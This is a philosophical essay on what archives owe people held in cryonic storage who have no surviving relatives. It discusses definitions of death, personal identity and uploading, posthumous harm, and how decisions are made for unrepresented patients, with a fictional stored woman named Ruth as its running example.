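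The fire does suggest that a custodian that owes stored people respect has one modest duty to keep a second copy of the index, with each person's name, documents and stated wishes, because revival would be worth much less to them without it. This is a minimal form of remembering, and a clerk who never knew any of them could do it.

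## What can be owed to a person who is stored and not running

Outliving one's family may not lower one's moral status, but this helps a stored person only if that person still exists. Suppose a woman named Ruth signed up for storage, wrote that she wanted to wake, and died without relatives. Her vitrified brain has been in the archive for eighty years. What the custodian owes her depends on what the container holds, and there are three plausible views of what that is.

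The stored record may be the remains of a dead person. If so, its custodian is roughly in the position of an undertaker or executor, and should handle the remains decently, follow the person's instructions and keep any promises made to them. The custodian has no duty to wake the person, because there is nobody who can wake.

Ruth may instead be dormant, like a patient under deep anaesthetic. Destroying her brain would then kill her or be just as bad, and letting it thaw would be like abandoning a patient. Once doctors could revive her, she would have a claim to treatment, unless she had refused it or it would place too great a burden on other people.

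The brain may instead contain a description from which someone could make a new person, who would remember Ruth's life and believe she was Ruth. The custodian is then more like a couple deciding whether to have a child. The couple owes nothing to a child they never have, but they can wrong a child by bringing it into a life of misery.

| Reading | Who has a claim | Keeping the record | Reviving someone from it |
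|---|---|---|---|
| Remains | The person who lived, if anyone | A duty if she wished it or the custodian promised it | Impossible, so no duty |
| Dormant person | The person in storage | A duty like a hospital's to an unconscious patient | A duty once it is safe and affordable, unless she refused |
| Description of a new person | Nobody, until the new person exists | No duty to the possible new person | No duty, and a duty not to if the life would be miserable |

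The remains reading and the new-person reading may both be true of one record, because the dead can leave descriptions of themselves. If so, Ruth's wishes about her brain would still matter, and so would the ethics of creating someone.

### Definitions of death

The law already treats people in cryonic storage as remains. It classes them as anatomical donations, with no rights, according to Cerullo (2016) in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*. A preservation team has to wait for a declaration of death before it starts, because preserving a living patient would usually count as killing her.

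The philosophers Adam Buben and Patrick Stokes describe the difficulty this creates in *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death*, on the Blog of the APA. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law in the United States, counts someone as dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of all functions of the entire brain. If death is irreversible, Ruth is dead today only if nobody will ever be able to revive her, so whether she is alive now would depend on engineers who haven't been born yet. Buben and Stokes find this absurd, because being alive seems to be a fact about an organism's own body, unlike being the second-tallest player in a football team, which can change when somebody else leaves.

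Cryonicists usually prefer a different definition of death, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle published in 1992. In *Information-Theoretic Death*, he holds that a person is dead only when the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. He compares the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The machine stops at once, but the pattern on its disk survives, and someone could repair the machine with enough effort. Cremation destroys the pattern. On this view, a person whose brain is well preserved by chemical fixation and vitrification is probably not dead, although she is legally and clinically dead.

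The words "in principle" partly answer Buben and Stokes. On Merkle's definition, Ruth's condition depends on the present state of her brain and the laws of physics. If enough structure remains, she isn't dead, even if civilisation collapses tomorrow and no one ever builds the repair machines. But nobody can currently tell whether a given brain meets this standard, and a standard that ignores all practical limits on repair is very generous.

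The definition also assumes a disputed view of what a person is. Merkle argues that a particular brain defines a mind, that the brain is a physical object, and that a finite number of bits can describe any physical object of limited size. He says a digital description could therefore capture a mind completely, as an MP3 file captures a piece of music. But a complete description of a thing isn't usually the thing. If a house burns down and builders put up an identical one from the plans, the owners have a new house. Taken literally, the definition also implies that if technicians slice up, scan and throw away a man's brain, he is not dead as long as the file exists. Anyone who thinks a person is a living organism will see this as a good reason to reject the definition.

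The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes a more biological account, on which an organism dies when it loses the capacity for the activities by which it maintains itself. A frozen embryo has stopped all such activity, but warming restarts it, so the embryo has kept the capacity and isn't dead. Warming alone would leave Ruth's brain tissue damaged. On this account she has died, and any future doctors who revived her would be restoring a life that had ended.

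It is less clear how much the word "dead" matters. Buben and Stokes report that David Hershenov proposed in 2003 to drop irreversibility from the definition of death, so that a dead person might live again. If he is right, Ruth could be dead now and still have decades of life to lose. The custodian would presumably have much the same duty not to destroy her brain whether we called her dead or suspended. The dormant reading therefore doesn't really depend on calling her alive, but it does require that the person who wakes would be Ruth.

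The choice of definition can matter a lot before storage, though. In 1989 Thomas Donaldson, who had brain cancer, asked the California courts to let physicians hasten his death so that cryonicists could preserve his brain before it deteriorated further. The courts refused. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* argues that under the information-theoretic definition of death this would not have been euthanasia, and calls it "cryocide" instead.

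### Sleep, coma and deep cooling

Cerullo, who writes for the Brain Preservation Foundation, regards brain preservation as a life-saving medical procedure. He argues that the electrical activity behind consciousness stops every night, and that the person persists as physical structure, which restarts consciousness in the morning. We don't think people lose their moral status in dreamless sleep, so a stored brain with the same structure shouldn't lose it either.

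Surgery under deep cooling is a better comparison than sleep, because a sleeping brain stays active. According to the Cryonics Archive's *Various meanings of death*, surgeons have cooled patients to 18 °C, and in one case to 9 °C, until electrical activity in the brain stopped, and the patients recovered without neurological harm. *Defining Death* similarly cites cardiac arrest as a case in which life can pause briefly without the loss of the information that a person values. While a surgical patient is this cold, nothing is going on in her mind, yet it would be murder to burn her. The structure of her brain is presumably what survives the interruption. *You Only Live Twice*, an essay urging readers to sign up for cryonics, concludes that filling someone with cryoprotectant and cooling them slowly is "not a secure way to erase a person."

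A reader of that essay objected that being refrigerated for a few minutes differs from being frozen for ten years or more, since proteins and membranes break down. But a brain barely changes in liquid nitrogen, so the important damage happens before storage begins. The comparison may hold for a brain that a team reached within minutes and fail for one it reached after two days, even if both have been stored equally long.

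A more serious difference is that nobody has woken from vitrification. Doctors call a coma reversible because other patients have woken from similar ones, and a surgeon who cools a patient has the same kind of evidence. Ruth is more like a comatose patient whose doctors have no way to wake them and don't know whether one is possible, and hospitals eventually stop treating some of those patients.

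It also matters how much of the work of waking the person's own body does. A sleeper wakes without help, and a cooled patient needs only warmth and a pump until her own cells take over. A vitrified brain would need extensive repair, and the most likely route for a chemically fixed one is emulation. The more the repairers contribute, the more revival resembles manufacture rather than waking, and running a scan from a disk involves no part of the original brain.

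The comparison also supports a duty not to destroy Ruth better than it supports a duty to revive her. A sleeper will wake without help, so killing her takes away the waking life she was going to have, whereas Ruth will thaw unless someone replaces the nitrogen that boils off. Her claim against destruction could still be as strong as the sleeper's, and an archive that accepted her has taken on her upkeep, as a hospital takes on a patient's care at admission. But revival would be a form of aid, perhaps a very expensive one, and claims to aid normally depend on its cost and who else needs help.

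### Whether the one who wakes would be Ruth

In philosophy, the persistence question is what it takes for a person to continue existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* illustrates it with a man called Charlie, whose memories are erased and replaced with those of Guy Fawkes, centuries after Fawkes died. Either Fawkes has come back to life, or Charlie has survived with the wrong memories.

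According to psychological theories of identity, a future being is you if it inherits your memories, beliefs, preferences and capacity for thought in the right way. Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century have held some version of this view. According to biological theories, a future being is you if it is the same living organism. Charlie is probably gone if a psychological theory is right, but he is still there and badly confused if a biological theory is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there is no consensus or even a dominant view on what kind of thing we are. Some philosophers deny that there are any informative conditions for a person's survival.

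If Ruth was an organism, an emulation couldn't be her, because a program isn't an organism. Repairing a whole vitrified body might bring her back, but a stored brain is a harder case because it is only part of an organism. If her psychology makes her the same person over time, repair would bring her back and emulation might too. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whether her psychology has to continue in the same physical brain. Those who think it does would accept repair and reject emulation.

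In *The Singularity* (2010), the Australian philosopher David Chalmers examined emulation, which he called uploading, and found good arguments both for and against the view that the upload is the original person. In the argument against, technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and run the result. Dave is still there, so the program seems to be somebody else. Destroying his brain during the scan would not have changed the program, so it would apparently still have been somebody else, and Dave would have died.

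The opposing argument is based on replacing the brain gradually. In *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival*, R. Michael Perry describes a version in which tiny robots replace one cubic centimetre of a conscious person's brain each day, less than 0.1% of the whole, with artificial cells that do the same job. The process takes about four years, and the person notices nothing. If no single day's replacement kills her, she has survived as an artificial brain. Chalmers adds that the process could be sped up until it was almost instantaneous, and that it is hard to say at what speed it would begin to kill.

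Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is the safest kind for anyone who wants to survive it, and is less sure about the kind that scans and destroys the brain in one go. Gradual replacement in a conscious person requires a working brain, and Ruth's isn't working. Unless doctors can repair and restart it first, only the second kind is open to her.

A paused emulation avoids much of this dispute. Suppose a program made from Ruth's brain ran for ten years and then stopped with its state saved. The program may never have been Ruth, but if emulations can be conscious at all, somebody lived those ten years, made plans and possibly expected to wake. Restarting the program would continue that person's life without a change from brain to computer. The emulated person could therefore be dormant, even if the program's first run created a new person instead of continuing Ruth's life.

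The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what matters in survival. He imagined that surgeons transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body, and that two people wake, both with the original's memories and character. They can't both be the original, and there seems to be no reason to pick one over the other. Yet if only one half had survived, most philosophers who hold psychological theories of identity would say that the patient had survived, and it is difficult to see how the other half surviving too could make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity is what we have reason to care about, and that it usually accompanies identity but can occur without it.

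If Parfit is right, the choice between the dormant reading and the new-person reading matters less than it seems. Even if the emulation weren't Ruth, it might give her nearly everything she wanted from waking up. Creating it would then be unlike creating a stranger, because Ruth had a stake in it. Critics doubt that the emulation would give her what she wanted, and reply that someone facing destruction isn't much consoled to hear that a perfect replacement will go on believing it is her. Parfit's view also relies on what Ruth had reason to want while she was alive. If she no longer exists, her claim to a successor has force only if the interests of the dead still count.

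### Harm to the dead

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, argued that death is nothing to us. He thought that good and bad consist in sensation, and that we never meet our own deaths because we stop existing when death comes. The argument applies at least as well to events after death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a challenge to name who is harmed, what the harm is and when they suffer it. If the custodian sells Ruth's private papers eighty years after her death, the sale couldn't have upset her while she lived, and on the remains reading there is nobody for it to upset now.

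Walter Ott, in *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, describes a son who inherits his mother's laundromat and wonders whether he has to keep it open for her sake. Ott thinks there are no duties to the dead, because nobody exists to whom the son could owe them.

George Pitcher gave the best-known reply in 1984. He argued that we can describe a dead woman either as she is now or as she was when alive, and that anyone who breaks a promise to her wrongs the woman as she was when alive. He accepted that nobody can wrong her as she is now, because the dead are "so much dust" (quoted in Franchitti, *I Owe It to Her*). *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) explains how he extended this argument from wrongs to harms.

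Pitcher holds that an event harms someone when it goes against one of her more important interests or desires. People have interests in what happens after they die, such as whether their relatives bury or cremate them. They can also be harmed without knowing it. A father whose son has just died abroad has already suffered a terrible misfortune, even if the news takes a month to arrive. Pitcher argues that posthumous harm occurs while the person is alive. He supposes that the philosopher George Berkeley's son, who died at 14, had a condition that made his early death inevitable. Berkeley would then have had the misfortune of a son who was going to die young, even if Berkeley had died first and never found out. The son's later death would make it true that Berkeley had this misfortune all along, but it wouldn't cause anything in the past.

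The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended posthumous harm in the 1970s, but he then held that the harm is done to the interest itself, apart from its dead owner. He later drew on Pitcher's work and argued that the harm is done to the person as they were when alive. Feinberg also had a good argument about timing. Suppose one woman's life's work collapses an hour before her death and her friends hide it from her, while another's collapses an hour after her death. Both die content. It seems odd to say that the first woman suffered a serious harm and the second suffered none.

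Ernest Partridge disputed this in 1981. In his view, to have an interest in something is to stand to gain or lose by it. Nothing that happens now can change a completed life, so the dead have nothing to gain or lose, and their interests end at death. Partridge accepted Feinberg's link between events after a person's death and events hidden from the living, and he therefore denied that hidden events harm the living either. On this view, if someone slanders a man in a distant town and it never affects him, the slander is wrong but does not harm him. Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that the dead can be neither harmed nor wronged, and that other considerations, such as the claims of the heirs, can explain most of our convictions about wills and promises.

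This is a dispute about well-being. If a life goes badly only through what the person experiences, Partridge is right about both the dead man and the slandered one. If frustrated desires also make a life go badly, posthumous harm follows fairly easily. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* describes this as the usual defence of the idea, on which a later event harms someone by frustrating a desire she had while alive. Many people want their spouse to be faithful, not merely to seem faithful, and they will find Partridge's conclusion about hidden harms hard to accept.

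Hauskeller also argues that if it was already true during Ruth's life that a custodian would sell her papers, the sale was inevitable. This probably confuses truth with necessity. A correct guess that a coin will land heads is true when it is made, although the coin could still land tails. His further objection, which is more troubling for an archive, is that no life is ever finished if later events can make it better or worse. A philosopher's life would become bad when his masterpiece burned, good when somebody found a copy 200 years later, and bad again when everyone forgot him. Pitcher could say that only our knowledge of the life changes, but it is still strange that something a million years from now could determine how well Ruth's life went.

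Hauskeller thinks we can wrong the dead without harming them. He compares harming someone to kicking them, which requires them to be there, and wronging someone to remembering them, which doesn't. A custodian who accepts this has nearly as many duties as one who accepts posthumous harm, because breaking a promise to Ruth would still wrong her. The custodian would have to accept Ott's or Callahan's view to escape all direct duties to the dead.

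### Whether any step needs a mourner

On Pitcher's argument, the custodian's act would set back interests that Ruth herself formed, whether or not anyone misses her. In *Speaking of the dead*, Geoffrey Scarre also identifies the person as they were when alive as the real subject of posthumous slander, and he infers that moral status doesn't decline with time. If so, Ruth's claim is as strong after eighty years of silence as it was on the day she died.

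An interest can still lapse when the person or thing it concerns is gone. If Ruth wanted the custodian to send her sister flowers every year, the custodian has nothing left to do once the sister dies. A hope to be remembered can fail in a different way, because being forgotten would frustrate it. On Pitcher's account, that would be a misfortune for Ruth if the hope was important to her. But it would be one frustrated interest among several, and it wouldn't cancel her interest in the privacy of her papers.

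Critics of posthumous harm appeal more to the interests of the living. Partridge thinks that we should keep promises to the dead because the living need to know that others will keep promises to them. In his example, Alfred Nobel would have had little reason to endow his prizes if people in his time had routinely ignored wills. This argument requires living people who make plans, but they don't have to be mourners. However, secretly breaking a promise to someone whom nobody knows does very little damage to public trust. Partridge could reply that the rule matters more than the single act. If archives kept promises only when somebody was checking, nobody who expected to outlive their family could rely on an archive. This seems a good answer for an archive with many clients. On Callahan's view, by contrast, a custodian may have hardly any reason to follow the wishes of a person who left no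 heirs and no bequest to any cause.

It isn't obvious which of Ruth's interests would survive on the remains reading. Her main wish was to wake up, which no one can grant on this reading. She wanted storage as a means to waking, and people usually stop wanting a means when the end becomes impossible, as a traveller stops wanting a ticket for a cancelled train. So if the custodian were certain that the record was only remains, her wish for storage would give little reason to keep storing it. Other wishes don't depend on revival. For example, she may not have wanted anyone to read her memories or use her brain in experiments.

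### Making someone new

If the record is a description from which someone could make a new person, the closest guide is the ethics of having children. Most people think a couple who know that any child of theirs would live in constant agony have a strong reason not to conceive, but few think a couple who could have a very happy child have a duty to do so for the child's sake. The philosopher Jan Narveson drew attention to this pair of judgements in 1967, and Jeff McMahan later named it the Asymmetry.

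One explanation is that a miserable child exists and can complain, but if nobody conceives a happy child, there is no one to complain of missing out. But the reason not to conceive the miserable child applies before that child exists. If future misery counts before there is anyone to suffer it, future happiness arguably should too. Utilitarians who want the largest total of welfare accept this and conclude that we have a reason to create happy people. Others say that happiness gives some reason to create a person but not enough for a duty. A defender of the Asymmetry can answer that duties to people exist to prevent justified complaints, and that only one of the couple's options would produce anybody with a complaint.

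Risk raises a further problem, because any child might turn out to be miserable. If that possibility counts against conception and the chance of happiness counts for nothing, nobody should ever have children. Defenders usually reply that likely happiness can outweigh the risk of misery within the same life, even though it creates no duty to begin that life. This matters for emulations because the first ones would be much riskier than an ordinary birth, and a custodian couldn't assume that the good outcomes would outweigh the bad ones.

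On the new-person reading, the record gives nobody a claim to revival. Deleting it wouldn't wrong the person an engineer might have made from it, however happy that person would have been. But it would be wrong to run the record if the resulting person could be expected to suffer. Damage that falls short of misery is a harder case. If a scan lost twenty years of memories but left the emulated person with a life worth living, a new person could hardly complain, because the alternative was never to exist. But if the emulated person were Ruth, she could reasonably object that the custodian should have waited for a better method.

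A living relative matters more on this reading than on the others. People mostly create new people because somebody wants them, and a granddaughter might want someone with her grandfather's memories. Her wish would give the custodian a reason to run his record, but the custodian wouldn't owe that to the person who would wake. Nobody wants Ruth back in that way. Ruth herself may have wanted a successor, but her wish wouldn't give anyone a duty to run her record, just as a man who stores sperm in the hope of a child after his death doesn't give anyone a duty to have the child.

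### Acting without knowing which reading is true

A custodian will have to act long before philosophers agree on any of this, and faces two kinds of uncertainty. One is the factual question of whether the brain still holds what made Ruth who she was. Better microscopes and animal experiments could reduce that uncertainty. The other is whether the person who woke would be Ruth, which Perry argues evidence will never settle. The revived person would remember Ruth's life and insist on being her under either theory, so no experiment could tell the theories apart.

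Perry therefore recommends choosing between the theories by their consequences. He prefers an expansive policy, on which a person survives in a copy unless some reasonable test could show otherwise, to a restrictive one, which assumes that survival may require the original body. Choosing by consequences is sensible for people deciding how they themselves will be stored, and someone who holds the restrictive view can pay to preserve the whole body. This method is less suitable for a custodian choosing for others. Perry notes that after a successful upload the brain would be superfluous and might be discarded, so the expansive policy also saves the custodian money. Being desirable doesn't make a theory more likely to be true, and if the expansive theory is false, Ruth is the one harmed.

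Alternatively, the custodian can estimate how probable the dormant reading is. The physicians surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median probability of 25.5% that the relevant information survives in an excellent case. Suppose, for illustration, that the custodian also gives even odds that the person who woke would be the person who died. The chance that a well-preserved record contains a dormant person is then about 13%, without accounting for the possibility that no one ever develops revival. The chance would be much lower for a brain that a team reached after two days.

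Philosophers who study moral uncertainty disagree about how to act on such a figure. Some think people should act on the moral view they find most probable, which here would mean treating the record as remains or as a description. Others would weigh each view by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. Almost everyone weighs probability and stakes when the uncertainty is factual. A demolition crew that thinks there is a 13% chance someone is asleep in the building doesn't go ahead, even though the building is probably empty. Much of the doubt about Ruth is factual, so the custodian can't just go with the most likely reading. Weighing has its own problems, because even a tiny chance that a record is a person could justify almost any expense. Deciding whether to keep or delete records includes deciding how much to spend on such a chance.

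The custodian can make some choices without settling whether Ruth is dormant or dead. If she had refused revival, her refusal would count against it in either case, and nobody has a duty to create a new person. If the only available method would produce someone in constant distress, using it would be wrong whether or not that person was Ruth. The custodian should also avoid destroying the brain to scan it while waiting is still possible, because the destruction would rule out repair, the only route to revival that many theories of identity would accept.

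The readings lead to different conclusions when storage is expensive and Ruth's wishes give no other reason to continue it. The reason to keep her is then mostly the chance that she is dormant. That chance depends on how quickly the team reached her, the state of the tissue and what a person is. Having no relatives may have lowered it eighty years ago, if nobody was there to phone the team, but having none now doesn't lower it further.

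## Who is responsible for a person without survivors, and who decides

Somebody has to top up the nitrogen around Ruth's brain and keep her file readable, and somebody will eventually have to decide what happens to her. A family usually does both for a helpless person. When the family has died out, the duty to care for her and the authority to decide for her can go to different people, and there are reasons to separate the two roles.

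### The duties a family leaves behind

Robert Goodin's theory of special duties explains why Ruth's protection needn't end with her family. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), he imagines hundreds of people on a beach watching a swimmer drown. If they all rushed in, they would get in each other's way and more people would probably drown, so the community appoints a lifeguard. The lifeguard has a special duty, but its moral force comes entirely from everyone's duty to save the swimmer. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor for a similar reason.

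Sometimes no one has been assigned responsibility for a person. Goodin describes an acutely ill patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error. The error doesn't entitle the doctors to ignore him, and he becomes the "residual responsibility" of all of them. Similarly, the world's states together owe a refugee a home, although no particular state does.

On this view, Ruth's relatives were her lifeguards, and their deaths ended the assignment but not the duty behind it. The theory also applies to the 400 stored people who still have relatives. Goodin thinks a state may press its own citizens' claims hard only if everyone else has a protector too. Similarly, a granddaughter who lobbies for a better container for her grandfather does nothing wrong if somebody is speaking for the other 9,600, but her success may come at their expense if nobody is.

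The weakness is that a duty belonging to everyone is easy to leave to someone else. The hospital can correct its error within the hour because it has a short list of doctors and a manager who will notice, but Ruth has neither. Goodin says one of our more important duties is to organise politically so that the community as a whole does what individuals won't. For stored people, this would presumably mean a public body that assigns each of them a protector, and no such body exists.

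A different objection is that duties derived from general ones are too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* raises it against consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results. If my duty to a friend is just an efficient way of doing good, it disappears whenever a stranger would benefit slightly more. Yet most people think I should keep a promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good. Suppose the archive promised to store Ruth, but the money would do slightly more good in a children's hospital. A purely derived duty seems to let the archive break its promise. Goodin would resist this, since he wants people to do their assigned tasks and leaves reassignment to another level of decision. But he accepts that general duties can override special ones, at least at the margins. A custodian that promised to store Ruth probably owes her something that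 his theory doesn't fully capture.

Seglow (2010) fundamentally disagrees with the theory, arguing that the duties of people who belong together come from the relationship itself. Her brother's duty would then have ended when he died, and nobody could inherit it. Strangers could still have general duties to her.

### Dependence on the custodian

In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985), Goodin argues that our special responsibilities come from other people's vulnerability to us, and not, as traditionally thought, from voluntary commitments such as promises. This makes them much wider, because many more people are vulnerable to us than have ever received a promise from us. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post about a book he also published in 1985, the more someone's interests depend on your choices, the greater your responsibility to protect them.

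Hardly anyone depends on another party as completely as Ruth depends on her custodian. Goodin's argument applies even to a custodian that never agreed to be one. Suppose a property company buys a bankrupt archive's building and finds forty full containers in the basement. On Goodin's view, the company became responsible for the people in them when it gained the power to let them thaw. If responsibility required a promise, the company would owe them very little.

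The company could complain that this makes it pay for an accident. The complaint has some force, but the company can be responsible for protecting people without having to pay for them forever. It could meet that responsibility by keeping the containers cold while it looks for somebody better placed to take them. A more practical worry is that cautious organisations will turn away clients without families if custody brings an open-ended burden. That is a reason to share the cost, but it doesn't show that no such burden exists.

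Dependence also can't establish that Ruth has interests, since a sourdough starter in a freezer depends on its owner too. If Ruth has claims, the argument shows who is responsible for her, but what the container holds determines whether she has any.

The most important limit is that Ruth's dependence obliges the custodian to protect her but does not entitle it to decide what she would want. Similarly, a patient under anaesthetic depends entirely on the surgeon, which is a reason for the surgeon to follow the consent form closely and not improvise. Goodin himself was uneasy about leaving dependent people to private benefactors. He argued that the welfare state could meet the conditions for a morally acceptable relationship of dependency, while more individualised help could not.

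### Recorded wishes, likely wishes and best interests

When a patient can't make decisions, doctors look first for an advance directive, a document stating the patient's wishes. If it doesn't settle the matter, they turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. If there is too little evidence to tell what the patient would have chosen, they decide according to the patient's best interests. *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Patients in the ICU* (Pope, Bennett and colleagues, 2020), a policy statement of two American medical societies, keeps the same priorities for patients who have no surrogate. It recommends using everything known about the patient's preferences and values, and relying on best interests if nothing is known.

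Recorded wishes survive the loss of a family best, because a document can outlast everyone who knew its author. But those people can no longer explain what the author meant. Suppose Ruth's form reads, "Revive me only if I can be independent." Her sister might have known that Ruth wrote this the week after visiting their mother in a nursing home, and that she meant living without a nurse. The sister might also have known about a later letter. A stranger might think Ruth meant having money of her own.

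Choosing as Ruth would have chosen is hardest without survivors, since it relies on someone remembering what she was like. The custodian could read her letters and diaries, although she might have hated that. Relias Media's *Patients Without Surrogates Pose Ethical Challenges at End of Life* lists substitutes hospitals can use, such as asking what an average, reasonable patient would have wanted, or minimising foreseeable harm. People who sign up for cryonics are not average, so the archive would do better to ask what most of its own clients wanted. That would still be a guess about Ruth, and a worse guess about somebody whose relatives enrolled them.

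Judging the best interests of someone in severe pain requires almost no acquaintance with them. But whether it would be good for Ruth to wake among strangers in an unfamiliar century depends on what she cared about. The best-interests standard also fits a stored record only if she is dormant. If the record is her remains, she has at most surviving interests, meaning interests from her life that people can still serve or set back. If it is a description of a new person, the person whose interests would count doesn't exist yet.

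One advantage the archive has over a hospital is that it can take longer to decide. An intensive care team may have to decide within days, and the treatment it continues in the meantime can be painful. As far as anyone knows, a stored record feels nothing, so the custodian can spend years looking for the missing letter, and the only cost of the delay is storage.

### Patients with nobody to speak for them

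Hospitals already make decisions for people who can't decide, left no directive and have no surrogate. Clinicians call them unrepresented patients or, in older writing, the unbefriended. *Life Support for Patients without a Surrogate Decision Maker* (White, Curtis and colleagues, 2007) followed all 3,011 adults who entered intensive care at seven American medical centres over six months in 2004 and 2005. The researchers contacted the attending physicians twice a week. Physicians filled in a questionnaire about any unrepresented patient for whom they had considered limiting life support, or would have done so if there had been a relative to ask.

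Of the 451 patients who died in intensive care, 25, or 5.5%, were unrepresented. The share ranged from zero at one hospital to 27% at another. The questionnaires covered 37 patients. In 30 of these cases the intensive care team made the decision alone or with one other attending physician. A hospital committee reviewed six cases and a court reviewed one, even though the American College of Physicians recommended judicial review for all such cases. In five cases the physician hadn't considered limiting treatment but would have if a surrogate had been available, so these patients probably received more treatment because they had no relative.

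The numbers are small, and all seven hospitals had academic affiliations. The physicians were also describing their own conduct and may have left things out, but doctors who mainly wanted to look good would hardly have reported so many departures from the guidelines.

Later counts are patchy and measure different things. Pope and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of critical care clinicians and hospital doctors saw at least one unrepresented patient a month. They also cite a 2006 study in which 16% of patients admitted to intensive care were unrepresented, but Pierson (2007) notes in *Making Decisions about ICU Care When There is No Next of Kin* that it covered only one West Coast hospital. *Current situation of the hospitalization of persons without family in Japan* reports that about 70% of the hospitals in a national survey admit someone without family each year, though some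 of those patients can presumably decide for themselves. It also gives an estimate of 70,000 unbefriended people in the United States as of 2017. For *The Prevalence and Characteristics of Unrepresented Adults Admitted to Korean Hospital Settings*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 37 staff from 22 South Korean hospitals, who thought such patients were few but more common in public hospitals than in private ones.

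In *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2025), the law professor Thaddeus Pope tells geriatricians that patients who seem unrepresented usually aren't. An archive should therefore begin by searching, since some of the 9,600 may have relatives. But a great-grandniece who has never heard of Ruth may not be much help. Pope and colleagues also want hospitals to involve people from outside the family who have shown concern for the patient and know the patient's values. For Ruth, an old colleague's published memoir might be more helpful than the great-grandniece.

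When the search fails, American practice varies a lot. Pope and colleagues list five states, including Oregon and Connecticut, whose laws let the attending physician decide alone. This is quick, and the physician knows the patient's condition. Some patients may prefer it. White and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of homeless people without family said they would rather have a physician decide than a court-appointed guardian. But physicians facing the same case make very different choices, which seem to reflect their own characteristics as much as the patient's. Some physicians, like some relatives, are also poor judges of what a patient would choose. According to Pope and colleagues, most unrepresented patients receive too much treatment, partly because their doctors fear lawsuits or earn more by treating them, while others receive too little because nobody is there to object.

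Pope and his co-authors recommend a committee with members from several professions. Such a committee makes the treating doctors state their reasons to people who can challenge them, and White and colleagues add that its members sometimes think of new ways to find a relative. But a committee can be slow to meet, its members may lack expertise, and they may favour the hospital if they all work there.

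A public guardian is more independent but may know nothing about the patient. *Making care decisions for patients who can't* describes a woman under state guardianship whose parents wanted to let her die but couldn't authorise a do-not-resuscitate order. She died after three months in hospital, during which staff responded to six emergencies of the kind that call for resuscitation.

For an archive, a committee that includes outsiders looks like the best of these procedures, because its main fault is delay, which does Ruth little harm. A guardian's ignorance is also less of a drawback when nobody else knows her either. Until a decision is made, the custodian needs a default. A nurse interviewed for *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw* said that staff typically do everything to keep an unrepresented patient alive until they can identify someone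 involved with them. An archive's equivalent is to continue storage. But a hospital's default usually lasts for days or weeks, until the patient recovers or dies, while an archive's could last for centuries. Any guardian or committee would have to be a permanent office, since the first people to serve will die long before the question is settled.

### Unclaimed bodies and abandoned embryos

Britain's Anatomy Act of 1832 allowed whoever lawfully held a dead body to give it to anatomists for dissection, unless a relative demanded burial. The dead person could also have prevented it by objecting in writing, or aloud before two witnesses during the final illness. Workhouse masters held the bodies of paupers who died there, so in practice anatomists dissected poor people who had no family to bury them. An archive could easily do the same with stored people, since it physically holds them and they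 have no surviving relatives to object. If it treated the lack of an objection as permission, it could use their brains for research or sell their scans.

The question is still open in the United States, where the law classifies cryonics patients as anatomical donations. In December 2025, Pope spoke about organ donation by unrepresented people to a committee of the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model state laws. His page *Unrepresented / Unbefriended Patients* shows that the committee's subjects include protections for unrepresented donors.

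Los Angeles County cremates its unclaimed dead, keeps the ashes for about three years in case someone comes for them, and then buries them together at an annual ceremony. This is a fair model for an archive if stored records are only remains, but a poor one if the stored person is dormant, because the waiting period is meant to benefit relatives, not the stored person.

Fertility clinics have a similar problem with frozen embryos when patients stop paying and don't answer letters. The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine has advised that a clinic may thaw and discard such embryos if a long time has passed, the clinic has tried hard to reach the patients, and the patients left no written instructions. But the clinic may not give the embryos to another couple or use them for research without consent. In Britain, a five-year legal limit on storage ran out in 1996,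 and clinics destroyed about 3,300 embryos whose parents hadn't replied or couldn't be found.

The rule against experimenting on abandoned embryos works well for an archive, because nobody's silence then counts as consent. The permission to discard them is a poor fit, because an embryo never had wishes and the missing people are those who planned to use it. Ruth made the plan herself, and she may be in the container. The comparison is closer if her record only describes a possible new person, but even then the record may contain her memories, while an embryo has no privacy to protect.

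### The custodian's conflict of interest

The custodian's own interests may differ from Ruth's. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* advises clients to buy more life insurance than preservation requires, as a buffer against inflation and unexpected transport costs. Any surplus goes into the organisation's general operating fund unless the client directs it elsewhere. The organisation states this openly, and the money may well help keep it running. But once a custodian has a client's money, it gains financially by spending less on that client's care, and a person without survivors has nobody who will ask where the money went.

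Other payment schemes would create other temptations. A custodian that draws an annual fee from a trust has a reason to keep storing a record it knows is ruined. How to fund storage is part of the decision about keeping records, but whoever makes that decision shouldn't gain from it. Organisations could also be tempted by prestige. The first to revive someone would become famous, and a person without relatives would be a convenient subject for a risky first attempt because no family could sue if it went wrong.

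In a history of failed preservations for the magazine *Cryonics*, R. Michael Perry (1992) argues that only people who have arranged their own preservation should maintain stored patients or pay for them. He observes that the relatives who gave up on early patients generally hadn't signed up themselves, while committed cryonicists have fought to keep people they hardly knew in storage. He is probably right that people who have signed up are less likely to neglect patients. But people who have staked their own future on storage may find it hard to believe that someone else didn't want it, and they will tend to interpret unclear evidence of that person's wishes in favour of storage.

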